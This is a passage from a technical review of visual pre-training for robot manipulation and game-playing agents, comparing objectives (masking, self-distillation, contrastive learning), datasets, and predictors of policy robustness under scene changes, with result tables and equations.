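Players upload huge amounts of gameplay video, usually without a record of the keys they pressed. In 2022, Baker and colleagues addressed this problem for Minecraft with Video PreTraining (VPT). *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) describes how they paid contractors to play while a program recorded their actions, then trained an inverse dynamics model on the recordings. They used this model to label a much larger collection, 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning. Labelling is easier than playing because the model is also given the frames that follow each action. VPT learned behaviour as complex as mining diamonds, but only in Minecraft.

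The labels can be less reliable than they seem. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) warns that high average accuracy can hide failures on keys that players rarely press. The method also gave uneven results across activities in the game Cyberpunk 2077.

*NitroGen* takes its action labels from videos in which players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video and trained a network to read the buttons and joysticks. In a test on six games, it read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. They kept the 55% of the footage with the most activity, because otherwise the agent too often chose to do nothing. They also covered the controller picture during training so the agent couldn't copy it.

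To test transfer, they left one game out of pre-training and then fine-tuned the agent on it. Compared with training the same network from scratch, this produced a relative gain in task completion of 10% on average in a game seen from above at an angle, and of 25% in a 3D action game. The researchers suggest that the second game benefited more because the training videos included more games like it.

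Without fine-tuning, NitroGen does badly in unfamiliar games. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) tested it on five, where its average score was 0.064. Four general-purpose vision-language models scored between 0.278 and 0.463, with GPT-5.5 the highest. The comparison puts NitroGen at a disadvantage because it can't follow written instructions and acts on a single frame. But it shows that training on 40,000 hours of other people's button presses did not enable NitroGen to work out what a new game requires.

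Transfer to a closely related game is more promising. *GameWAM* (2026) trained an agent on Minecraft, and it kept some of its skills in VoxeLibre, a similar block-based game, without further training. The researchers tested only six simple tasks, such as chopping down a log, and translated the controls for the agent. *Player-1* (2026) trained an agent on demonstrations, then by reinforcement learning in 16 artificial games. The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to games outside that set. The paper suggests that many games share basic demands, such as precise aiming and sustained movement.

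### Actions belong to a body

Critics of action-based pre-training reply that actions tie an encoder to a particular body or game, because each has its own set of commands.

Some evidence for this comes from robotics. DROID contains only recordings made with a two-fingered gripper. When Jiang and colleagues retrained R3M on it, the encoder got better at simulated gripper tasks but worse at tasks with a robotic hand. MCR also gained less from the robot data on hand tasks. MCR succeeded on a real arm of a different model from DROID's, but that arm had the same type of gripper, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

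CAIP has the opposite bias, towards human hands. On three simulated tasks with a gripper, it scored 77.8% and SigLIP 2 scored 72.2%, a difference of two successes in 36 trials (12 per task). CAIP scored higher than SigLIP 2 only when trained on all its data. Versions trained on 20% and 50% of the data scored 50.0% and 61.1%. The scores rose with more data and showed no sign of levelling off, so more video of human hands might help grippers too.

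In games, pre-training transfers some skills better than others. With 30 hours of play from the new 3D action game, pre-training improved NitroGen's performance by 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but by only 5% in tasks specific to that game. Fighting and moving around are similar in many games, so those skills carry over.

However, learning from actions doesn't always make features narrow. In the Atari comparison by Kim and colleagues, inverse dynamics did almost as well as the best video-based objective in games with new mechanics. Inverse dynamics only has to identify what the agent did, whereas behaviour cloning also has to learn which action a player would choose.

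One way to avoid the problem is to learn the actions separately for each body. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu et al., 2026) describes Mirror, which starts with a model that generates videos of how to do a task. The agent tries to follow these videos, records what its actions do, and uses the recordings to improve its inverse dynamics model. Mirror needs no rewards or previously recorded actions, and it learned to obtain an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. But a game agent can make thousands of mistakes with little consequence, while a robot learning this way would have to make them with real objects.

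## Whether the objective or the training data makes the difference

Most arguments for a particular kind of pre-training are based on comparing finished encoders, which differ in more than their objective. If MVP outperforms R3M, for example, the reason could be the objective, the training images, or the network's design or size.

MVP's lead over CLIP on a real robot arm could come from its objective, its training data or both. Radosavovic and colleagues matched the two encoders for size, but MVP had learned mostly from first-person video and CLIP from captioned web images. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, nonetheless takes the lead as a sign that the objective matters, and not just the encoder's capacity.

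Rankings of pre-trained encoders also change with the simulator. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine frozen encoders in three simulators. Encoders trained on ImageNet performed best in MetaWorld, which has cartoonish graphics, while CLIP and DINOv2 did poorly there. DINO and DINOv2 did well in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, and R3M did well in SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot set-ups. Dong and colleagues attribute R3M's result to pre-training on robot images, although R3M was trained on video of people.

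Three of these encoders allow a fairer comparison of objectives because they share a network design and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. After fine-tuning in MetaWorld, the one trained on labels succeeded 68.3% of the time, MoCo v3 (a contrastive method) 67.1% and MAE 64.8%, a spread of less than four points. CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on far more data, reached 76.5% and 76.7%. Their larger lead may come from the extra data, but their objectives also differ.

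### One objective, five datasets

In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023) kept the objective fixed and changed the images, training the same vision transformer by masked autoencoding separately on a million images from each of five sources. ImageNet mostly has photographs of one central object. Kinetics has YouTube videos of all kinds of human action, and 100 Days of Hands has YouTube videos of hands using household objects. Ego4D is the first-person video that R3M and MVP learned from, and RoboNet shows robots pushing objects in a bin.

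They then fine-tuned each encoder by behaviour cloning on 13 simulated tasks and on three tasks with a real Franka arm, using 50 demonstrations for each real task. The arm had to stack one block on another, pour almonds from a cup into a bowl, and put an object in a toaster and shut the toaster. The tests used new cups, bowls and toaster objects. Each encoder had 25 trials at stacking, 15 at pouring and 10 at toasting. The table gives success rates in per cent.

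| Pre-training images | Simulation, average | Stacking | Pouring | Toasting | Real arm, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72 | 68 | 44 | 10 | 41 |
| Kinetics | 69 | 72 | 50 | 10 | 44 |
| 100 Days of Hands | 67 | 55 | 19 | 40 | 38 |
| Ego4D | 74 | 64 | 19 | 0 | 28 |
| RoboNet | 65 | 76 | 13 | 0 | 30 |
| VC-1 | 65 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 33 |
| MVP | 65 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 25 |
| None | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

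Pre-training on Ego4D gave the best results of the five sources in simulation but the worst on the real arm. RoboNet did little better on the arm, although its images look the most like those from a robot's camera. Parisi et al. and Schneider et al. had also gained nothing from pre-training on images from the simulators they tested in.

Dasari and colleagues think the variety of images matters more than how closely they resemble the task. Frames from one Ego4D video look similar, and objects such as blocks and cups rarely appear in them. RoboNet comes from a few laboratories, while ImageNet covers 1,000 kinds of object.

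The real-arm results are too noisy to establish this by themselves. Each average has a standard error of about seven points, so the best and worst of five equally good encoders would typically differ by about 16 points, which is the range in the table. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Dasari and colleagues repeated the real-arm tests with SimCLR and a small ResNet. Success was 44% with 100 Days of Hands, 32% with ImageNet, 31% with Kinetics, 25% with Ego4D and 21% with RoboNet. The same three sources scored higher than the same two, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

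MAE averaged 36% over the five sources and SimCLR averaged 31%. The two methods also used different networks, so the gap is only weak evidence that masking works better than contrastive learning.

Dasari and colleagues also trained on mixtures of the five sources. A million images drawn equally from each source gave 41% on the real arm, and two million drawn the same way gave the same score. Adding a million images from 100 Days of Hands to the first mixture raised the score to 60%, while adding a million from Ego4D, ImageNet or RoboNet lowered it by five or six points. VC-1 and MVP were trained with the same objective on more images, largely from Ego4D, but did worse than the encoder trained on ImageNet alone. Majumdar and colleagues had already found in simulation that the kind of footage they added mattered more than the amount.

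Dasari and colleagues tested variety directly in a smaller experiment. They trained one encoder on 500 ImageNet categories with 1,000 photographs each, and another on 1,000 categories with 500 each. Stacking succeeded 70% of the time with both. With the more varied set, the success rate for pouring rose from 16% to 32% and for toasting from 25% to 32%. These gains amount to a few extra successful trials, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

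### Simulation as a guide

Anyone choosing among the five sources by simulated score would have picked Ego4D. Across all their encoders, Dasari and colleagues found that simulated scores accounted for 32% of the variation in real ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57, so they go too far in describing the two as almost entirely uncorrelated. Such a correlation can help weed out very bad encoders, but it is a poor way to choose between good ones.

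Simulation was also a poor guide to how to train the policy. The researchers tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of the policy's units (here a fifth) during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout usually made block stacking worse in simulation but better on the real arm. In a harder version of the task, where a person pushed the block out of the gripper just before it closed, dropout raised the average success rate from 10% to 24%.

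### One dataset, several objectives

The opposite experiment keeps the images fixed and changes the objective. In *Visual Representation Learning with Stochastic Frame Prediction*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained six encoders of the same small transformer design on Kinetics video. They then trained policies by behaviour cloning on four suites from CortexBench and six tasks from RLBench, another set of simulated arm tasks.

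One of the six objectives, RSP, was their own. It predicts a later frame from the present one and a short random code that represents which of several possible futures occurred. During training, a small network infers the code from both frames, and a penalty keeps the code close to what another network could predict from the present frame alone. RSP also includes an ordinary masked autoencoding loss.

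*Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same video and network design for a method called CroBo. CroBo compresses a whole frame into one feature vector. It then hides 90% of the patches in a crop of that frame, and a decoder fills them in from the vector and the visible patches. The vector therefore has to record which objects are in the scene and where they are. The table gives unweighted averages over the tasks in each benchmark, scored out of 100. The MAE, DINO and SiamMAE scores in the last column come from Jang and colleagues' tests.

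| Objective | CortexBench, four suites | RLBench, six tasks | Franka Kitchen, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 55.5 | 17.3 | – |
| MoCo v3 | 50.5 | 20.3 | – |
| DINO | 60.8 | 31.2 | 38.7 |
| MAE | 60.1 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| SiamMAE | 58.3 | 8.4 | 30.4 |
| RSP | 64.5 | 42.9 | 45.3 |
| CroBo | – | – | 71.7 |

DINO and MAE scored about the same on CortexBench, but DINO was well ahead on the other two benchmarks. Much like DINO, SimCLR and MoCo v3 match altered views of a photograph, yet they did worse than MAE on CortexBench and about as well as it on RLBench. Grouping contrastive learning and self-distillation together as the alternative to masking is therefore misleading.

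"Masking" is just as loose a category. MAE, SiamMAE and CroBo all reconstruct hidden patches, but their scores in Franka Kitchen range from 26 to 72, a much wider spread than the gap between MAE and DINO. A method's settings matter too, since hiding 95% of the crop instead of 75% raised CroBo's average from about 53 to 69 in shorter training runs. RSP and CroBo probably benefit because their own developers tested them, whereas Jang and colleagues ran the older objectives with default settings.

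Each of these experiments used one source of video, so they can't show whether the methods would rank the same way with another. The same is true of Atari-PB, where CURL beat a modified MAE on identical recordings.

### Five objectives crossed with four kinds of image

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, varied both the objective and the training data. They took 241,000 images each from ImageNet, Ego4D, captioned web pictures, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. ImageNet pictures contain 1.7 objects on average, compared with 7.3 in COCO.

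On each source, they trained the same vision transformer with MAE, DINO, iBOT and two other masking methods, BEiT and SplitMask. iBOT adds masking to DINO. The student network receives an image with some patches hidden and predicts the category that the teacher network, which receives the whole image, assigns to each hidden patch. Because iBOT is both masked and self-distilled, it has no obvious place in a comparison between the two families.

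Wen and colleagues froze the encoders and trained policies by behaviour cloning on 13 tasks from Franka Kitchen and MetaWorld, with 25 demonstrations each. Plain MAE never trains its summary vector, so a policy that relies on that vector can make MAE look worse than it is. To avoid this, they trained a small attention layer to combine each encoder's patch tokens.

DINO and iBOT still led, and they generally did best when trained on ImageNet, but they lost much of their advantage when trained on COCO scenes. MAE also did worse with scenes, so the weakness isn't limited to self-distillation. MAE trained on first-person video, the combination used in MVP and much of VC-1, did only moderately well.

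The proposed explanation is that the encoders had stopped forming features for whole objects. Like contrastive learning, DINO matches crops of the same image, so it has the weakness that the MVP team had pointed out. Two crops of a cluttered kitchen may show different objects, such as a kettle and a chair.

To measure this, Wen and colleagues checked how well the encoder's attention picked out objects in a separate set of photographs. If $P$ is the area the encoder attends to and $G$ the true outline of the object, the score is

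$$J = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Across the DINO and iBOT encoders, it correlated with success on the robot tasks at 0.72.

### Grouping patches into objects

Wen and colleagues then designed SlotMIM to find the objects in a picture before comparing two crops. It builds on iBOT, which sorts patches into 8,192 categories. With that many categories, iBOT separates fine patterns and textures, which splits one object into many pieces. SlotMIM allows only 512 categories for COCO and 1,024 for the other sources. This bottleneck forces patches to share categories, and patches of the same object tend to end up together.

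Fewer categories alone aren't enough, because the groups may still have no consistent meaning from one view to the next. SlotMIM therefore adds a second loss, which trains the encoder to put a patch in the same category when it appears in two different crops. Finally, it combines the patches in each category into one vector, called a slot. If $z_i$ is the feature vector of patch $i$ and $p_{ik}$ the probability that it belongs to category $k$, the slot is essentially

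$$s_k = \sum_i p_{ik}\, z_i$$

A contrastive loss then matches slots of the same category across the two crops, and treats the other slots as non-matches. The kettle in one crop has to match the kettle in the other, not the chair. The whole loss is

$$L_{\text{SlotMIM}} = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{within}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{across}} + L_{\text{slot}}$$

where $L_{\text{within}}$ is iBOT's loss for hidden patches and $L_{\text{across}}$ is the loss for the same patch in two crops. When Wen and colleagues trained on COCO with the first term alone, the average picture broke into 20.7 groups. With all three terms it broke into 9.4, much closer to the number of objects in a COCO picture, and the overlap score rose from 39.3% to 43.9%.

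*Object-level Self-Distillation for Vision Pretraining* (2025) supports the general idea outside robotics. It compares objects instead of whole images and reports a 4.6% improvement over iBOT in image classification when the encoder also receives object outlines at test time.

In robotics, the gains were large. SlotMIM beat MVP and VC-1 at manipulation after training on only 241,000 images. The next table gives success rates in per cent for larger training runs. It uses the smaller versions of MVP and VC-1, which are about the same size as SlotMIM.

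| Encoder | Pre-training images | Franka Kitchen | MetaWorld | ObjectNav | ImageNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP | 4.6 million, mostly first-person | 49.7 | 70.1 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| VC-1 | 5.6 million, mixed | 58.1 | 73.3 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million, from the web | 64.0 | 38.8 | 65.8 | 59.1 |
| SlotMIM | 1.28 million, first-person | 86.0 | 84.2 | 48.4 | 65.4 |
| SlotMIM | 4 million, mostly scenes | 46.7 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 69.8 |

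The two SlotMIM rows are the clearest evidence that an objective can't be ranked without considering its training data. Trained on first-person video, SlotMIM is by far the best encoder for Franka Kitchen and the worst for ObjectNav. The version trained on scenes is the worst for Franka Kitchen but beats MVP and VC-1 on both navigation tasks. It also had more images, but that can hardly explain a 39-point drop on Franka Kitchen.

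### Why more data hurt some encoders

The amount of data mattered in a similar way. When Wen and colleagues went from 241,000 images to over a million, MAE improved at manipulation, while DINO and iBOT often got worse. They suggest that DINO and iBOT compress images too much. Both learn to give similar images similar features, and when trained on more images they may discard details needed for gripping, such as the exact position of a handle. MAE keeps those details because it has to reconstruct pixels. This might also explain why robotics researchers settled on MAE, since they usually started with millions of images.

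The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the encoders given more data also trained for longer. Each smaller run processed about 193 million images, counting repeats (241,000 images, 800 times each), and each larger run processed about 512 million. The longer training may have caused some of the loss of detail.

The compression account is also hard to reconcile with the claim that forming whole objects is the key. When Wen and colleagues raised the number of categories in SlotMIM from 512 to 1,024 on COCO, manipulation success rose from 74.8% to 78.4%, although the overlap score fell slightly. Another change that produced finer groups lowered the overlap from 43.9% to 40.8% but still raised success to 76.8%. A robot opening a cupboard may need to distinguish the handle more than it needs to recognise the whole cupboard. SlotMIM also formed finer groups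 when trained on first-person video, the data that gave its best manipulation results.

Dong and colleagues also found mixed results. An encoder's ability to separate objects in the simulator's own images correlated positively with policy success in RoboCasa (0.53) but negatively in MetaWorld (−0.27). Object-level features probably help more when the task depends on finding things in a cluttered room than when the same few objects always lie on a bare table.

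SlotMIM's better results with first-person video could also partly reflect the use of simulators. Wen and colleagues ran all their robot tests in simulation and took the manipulation tests from Franka Kitchen and MetaWorld. Dasari and colleagues used tasks from the same two suites, and in both, MAE did better with Ego4D, a first-person video dataset, than with any of the other four sources. On their real arm, however, Ego4D was the worst of the five.

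### An experiment that could settle it

When trained on the same data, DINO has usually beaten plain MAE if the encoder stays frozen and the dataset is small. Its lead depends on which images are used, and shrinks or disappears as the dataset grows. Plain contrastive learning has shown no consistent advantage over masking in robotics. Redesigned forms of masking, such as CroBo, have improved on MAE by more than DINO has. Researchers need to train each objective on each dataset again, with tighter controls, to find out which of these differences hold on other data.

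They could take four objectives and four datasets, train all 16 combinations with one network design, and let every run process the same number of images and use about the same amount of computing. The quantity to measure is how much the gap between two objectives changes with the data. Writing $y$ for the success rate, for DINO and MAE on photographs and scenes it is

$$\Delta = (y_{\text{DINO, photos}} - y_{\text{MAE, photos}}) - (y_{\text{DINO, scenes}} - y_{\text{MAE, scenes}})$$

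If $\Delta$ is close to zero for every such pair, researchers can rank objectives without mentioning the data. If it is large, they can rank only combinations of objective and data.

Each encoder would also need to be tested with behaviour cloning, both frozen and fine-tuned, and with reinforcement learning, because the answer might hold for only one of these. In Dong and colleagues' MetaWorld tests, CLIP and DINOv2 were among the weaker encoders when frozen but the best of five when fine-tuned.

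A large laboratory could afford the pre-training. One of Dasari and colleagues' runs took 64 graphics processors about a day and a half, so 16 runs would take roughly 1,500 processor-days. Robot time is harder to provide. At success rates near 50%, each combination needs about 400 trials for a $\Delta$ of ten points to be twice its standard error, whereas Dasari and colleagues gave each encoder 50. The 16 combinations would need 6,400 trials for each kind of policy. Simulation could replace many of these trials, but someone would first have to check that it ranks a few of the encoders in the same order as the real arm does.

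## Which encoders withstand changes of scene, and what predicts it

Most comparisons of pre-training objectives and datasets test policies in the same scenes used to train them. Outside the laboratory, a robot will encounter different lighting, tablecloths and clutter, and nobody will record new demonstrations for every change.

### Robot encoders in changed scenes

*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) tested 15 frozen encoders under visual shifts. Five of the ten tasks came from Franka Kitchen, such as opening a microwave, and five from MetaWorld, such as hammering a nail. Each policy learned from ten demonstrations. The researchers then changed the lighting or surface textures, which had never varied in the demonstrations, or added one, three or nine household objects as distractors.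 With three random seeds and two camera angles per task, they trained 60 policies for each encoder and ran 9,000 evaluations.

Four of the encoders were made for robots: R3M, two versions of MVP, and VIP, which learns from Ego4D video to judge progress towards a goal. R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard vision encoders in the original scenes, but the best of the four robot encoders ranked only seventh of 15 in the changed scenes. The smaller MVP encoder's average success rate fell from 39.9% to 6.6% between the original and changed scenes. A small transformer trained on ImageNet labels beat both R3M and MVP in both simulators. DINO, which learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, beat all three robot methods under every shift except distractors in MetaWorld.

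The encoders differed in objective and network design as well as training data, so these results don't show that video of people handling objects makes an encoder fragile. Six of the seven most robust encoders were transformers, while R3M and VIP are ResNets. Burns and colleagues tested three pairs of encoders that differed only in the network. The transformer was much more robust in two pairs, DINO and training on labels, and about equally robust in the third, MoCo v3. The choice of network may therefore explain part of R3M's poor results, but not MVP's, because MVP is a transformer.

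More data didn't guarantee robustness either. The small version of DINOv2 was distilled from a billion-parameter model trained on 142 million images, yet it did worse than DINO in both the original and the changed scenes.

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, later ran a similar test with 14 frozen encoders on ten MetaWorld tasks, changing the lighting and the table's texture. They also concluded that being designed for robots did not determine how well an encoder withstood such changes.

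### How well attention picks out objects

Burns and colleagues looked for a way to predict an encoder's robustness before training a policy. The best predictor they found comes from the attention weights inside a vision transformer, which set how much each patch contributes to the vector that summarises the image. In some encoders, the patches with large weights trace the outline of an object.

To compute the score, the researchers take the summary vector's attention weights in the last block of the network and average them over the block's attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights. They enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image and turn it into a mask that marks each pixel as object or background. They then compare the mask with the labelled outline in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection for testing segmentation. For each photograph, they divide the number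 of pixels that the mask and the object share by the number that the two cover together. If the mask covers 500 pixels, the object covers 400 and they share 300, the two cover 600 together and the picture scores 0.5. The final score is the average across photographs. Wen and colleagues later used the same overlap calculation in designing SlotMIM. The method needs no robot data or extra training.

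Across the ten transformers in the study, this score correlated strongly with success in the changed scenes. ImageNet classification accuracy and shape bias were both poor predictors. Shape bias is how often a network goes by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. It looked more promising for ResNets, but the researchers could measure it for only three. Success in the original scene partly predicted success in the changed ones, with large exceptions such as the smaller MVP.

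The comparison with ImageNet accuracy and shape bias was slightly uneven, because both measures need a classifier trained on the encoder's features and only seven of the ten transformers had one. The other three were the two versions of MVP and an encoder trained on ImageNet by masked autoencoding. Leaving them out could have changed how predictive the two measures appeared.

The correlation may also have another cause. DINO and MoCo v3 learned from recoloured and blurred copies of photographs, while the masked autoencoders learned from images with little or no alteration. Training on recoloured pictures could directly make an encoder robust to changes in lighting and produce tidy attention maps as a side effect. Burns and colleagues suspect that the choice of alterations matters more than whether training uses labels. But recolouring can hardly teach a network to ignore a sugar box on the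 table, so it doesn't easily explain why the transformers with the highest scores also kept the highest success rates as distractors were added.

Tsagkas and colleagues measured attention on the robot's own images instead of on web photographs. The share of attention that fell on the arm and the relevant objects had a correlation of 0.81 with success in changed scenes. They also calculated the entropy of the attention weights $a_i$,

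$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

which is zero if all the attention falls on one patch and about 5.3 if it spreads evenly over 196. Its correlation with success was −0.87, so policies did better when attention was concentrated. Only seven of their encoders were transformers, which is a small number for such correlations. Jiang and colleagues had found a similar relation, but with success in unchanged scenes.

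Good segmentation doesn't always go with good control. In *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), DINOv3 led to worse policies than its predecessor, DINOv2, even though it segments images better. The paper found no predictor that held up across simulators and after fine-tuning.

### A screwdriver on a real robot

Burns and colleagues also tested their prediction on ALOHA, a robot with two arms and four cameras. They compared the larger MVP with a MoCo v3 model of about the same size, which was not designed for robots but has a high segmentation score. Each policy's encoder started from the pre-trained weights, and each policy learned from 50 demonstrations that included picking up a screwdriver. The researchers then moved the screwdriver and changed the direction of the light.

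The policy that started from MoCo v3 picked up the screwdriver in four of ten attempts, and the one that started from MVP never did. Consistent with the prediction, MVP's policy failed to find the screwdriver, while MoCo v3's found it reliably but often gripped it at the wrong point.

The comparison is weak statistical evidence, though. If the two encoders were equally good, one of them would still have all four successes about 9% of the time. The encoders also differ in objective and training data, so their segmentation scores are only one possible reason for the gap. The screwdriver's position changed too, so this wasn't a test of appearance alone, and without success rates for the original set-up we can't tell how much of MVP's failure came from the shift.

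### Reading the state of the scene

An encoder might pick out a mug perfectly and still not record which way its handle points. Dong and colleagues therefore proposed a broader predictor, namely how accurately a simple readout can recover the scene's physical state from the encoder's features.

A simulator provides that state exactly. For each object, Dong and colleagues recorded its position, orientation, size and material. For the scene, they recorded the type of lighting and the robot's joint angles and gripper position. They averaged the encoder's features inside a box around each object and trained a single linear layer to predict the object's properties from that average. Another linear layer predicted the scene's properties from the average over the whole image. Because these layers are so simple, they can succeed only if the features already contain the information in an accessible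 form.

Accuracy at naming a material and error in locating a mug are on different scales, so the method rescales each result before averaging. Suppose there are $K$ properties. Let $r_k$ be an encoder's result on property $k$, with errors counted as negative, and let $b_k$ and $w_k$ be the best and worst results that any encoder achieved on it. The encoder's score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_k - w_k}{b_k - w_k}$$

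The best encoder on each property gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If accuracies for material run from 60% to 80%, an encoder with 75% gets 0.75. The score depends on which encoders are compared, so it is meaningful only within that comparison.

The nine encoders were a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP, MoCo v3, MAE, DINO, DINOv2, R3M, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The three simulators were MetaWorld, RoboCasa and SimplerEnv. Dong and colleagues analysed the tasks for SimplerEnv's two robots separately. Policies learned from 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the policies' success rates.

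| Measure | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State prediction | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Policy trained on five demonstrations | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Object segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Shape bias | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
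| Depth estimation | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Action error | 0.02 | −0.34 | −0.47 | −0.39 | −0.29 |

With nine encoders, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. State prediction passes that mark in all four columns, twice only just. Shape bias is the only other measure that passes it anywhere, and it does so in the wrong direction. (Low action error is desirable, so negative values in the last row may be what one would hope for, but they are weaker than those for state prediction.)

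State prediction is also fast. It took four minutes for a ResNet in MetaWorld, whereas training and testing a full policy took about 30 hours. For the policies trained on five demonstrations, the correlation in MetaWorld rose to 0.89 when Dong and colleagues ran 100 test episodes per task instead of five, but the work took about ten hours, and the extra testing didn't help in the other simulators.

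The low segmentation figures do not refute Burns and colleagues, who measured something different. Dong and colleagues trained a small network to draw object outlines from the encoder's features, which tests whether the outlines can be recovered from them. Burns and colleagues measured where the encoder's attention falls without any such training.

Dong and colleagues also measured a different outcome. They mostly correlated their score with overall policy success and didn't change the lighting or add clutter after training. Their closest test of a visual shift was RoboCasa, where the test scenes differ considerably from the training scenes. State prediction did well there, and segmentation had its best result. It would be reasonable to try state prediction as a guide to robustness, but the published correlations don't yet establish it as one.

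For the real-robot check, they rebuilt two of the WidowX tasks, putting a carrot on a plate and stacking cubes, with a different robot arm. They trained policies with five of the encoders on 100 demonstrations per task. Scores computed in the simulator had a correlation of 0.71 with real success. When they estimated the state from real camera images instead, the correlation was 0.53. With only five encoders, a correlation at least as strong as 0.71, positive or negative, would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

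The score can mislead when an encoder is good at reading properties that matter little for the task. In the simulated WidowX tasks, MAE was best at reading the positions and shapes of objects, which had little to do with success there, so its high average overstated how well its policies worked. The best single predictor of success was object size in MetaWorld and RoboCasa, but the gripper's position for the Google robot.

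### Describing a scene as a few objects

If finding objects makes a policy robust, one could build an encoder that represents each object separately. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a layer called slot attention to a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The layer condenses DINOv2's 196 patch tokens into ten vectors, called slots, each of which should represent one object or part of the background.

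The slots compete for patches. If $q_k$ is the query vector of slot $k$ and $u_i$ a vector computed from patch $i$, the share of the patch that goes to that slot is

$$a_{ik} = \frac{e^{q_k \cdot u_i/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_j e^{q_j \cdot u_i/\sqrt{D}}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors. The shares for each patch add up to 1, so a patch that one slot claims is mostly lost to the others. Each slot then becomes a weighted combination of its patches, and the process repeats. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct DINOv2's features from the slots alone, which rewards a sensible division of the picture.

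The team trained one version on COCO photographs and another on robot videos. They froze both and trained policies on MetaWorld tasks and on four real tasks with a Franka arm, such as placing plates in a dish rack. The table gives success rates in per cent after a change of scene, and each real-robot figure comes from 48 trials. Theia is an encoder that learned to imitate several other vision models.

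| Encoder | Simulation: distractors | Simulation: textures | Simulation: lighting | Real arm: distractors | Real arm: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| Theia | 65 | 28 | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 4 | 0 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| VC-1 | 6 | 0 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| R3M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slots, trained on photographs | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| Slots, trained on robot video | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

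The most informative comparison is between DINOv2 and the slots trained on photographs, because both use the same frozen DINOv2 network. In simulation, slots raised success by 21 points under new textures and 19 under new lighting, but lowered it by 18 with distractors. On the real arm, they helped with distractors as well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finding objects, because the slot layer was also trained on COCO, passes information from one frame to the next, and gives the policy far fewer vectors.

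Chapin and colleagues traced the poor performance with distractors to a shortage of slots. When they added objects to the table, features of the new objects leaked into the slots that held the gripper or the target. They then varied the number of slots in the version trained on robot video, training a new policy each time. Success among distractors rose from 34% with four slots to 60% with 20, but success in the original scene fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with 20. The extra slots probably split familiar objects into pieces, giving the policy more vectors to process.

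A policy needs to know where objects are as well as what they are. In another experiment, a separate segmentation model cut out the objects and DINOv2 encoded each one. The policy received no coordinates and never learned to control the arm properly.

### Marking objects without hiding the rest

A policy that receives only the objects somebody selected may miss the one that is in the way. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, therefore mark the important objects but keep the whole picture. If $F_i$ is DINOv2's feature vector for patch $i$, $P_i$ encodes the patch's position, and $M_i^{(r)}$ is 1 when the patch lies on selected object $r$ and 0 otherwise, the marked vector is

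$$S_i = F_i + P_i + \sum_r M_i^{(r)} e_r$$

Here $e_r$ is a vector learned for each selected role, such as the tool or the target. A small transformer then relates the marked patches to the unmarked ones. DINOv2 continues to train along with the policy. At test time, a person has to name the objects, and two existing vision models find them in the image.

A second technique repaints the selected objects in random colours during training and leaves everything else alone. The next table gives average success rates in per cent over seven simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. The last column shows results when every method was trained with random colours, applied to the whole image for plain DINOv2 and only to the selected objects for the others.

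| Method | New positions | Clutter | New object colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected objects only, image | 8.1 | 6.3 | 12.0 |
| Selected objects only, 3D points | 28.6 | 16.4 | 14.2 |
| DINOv2 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 with masks as extra input | 55.9 | 36.8 | 35.1 |
| RoboMP-DINOv2 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 72.5 |

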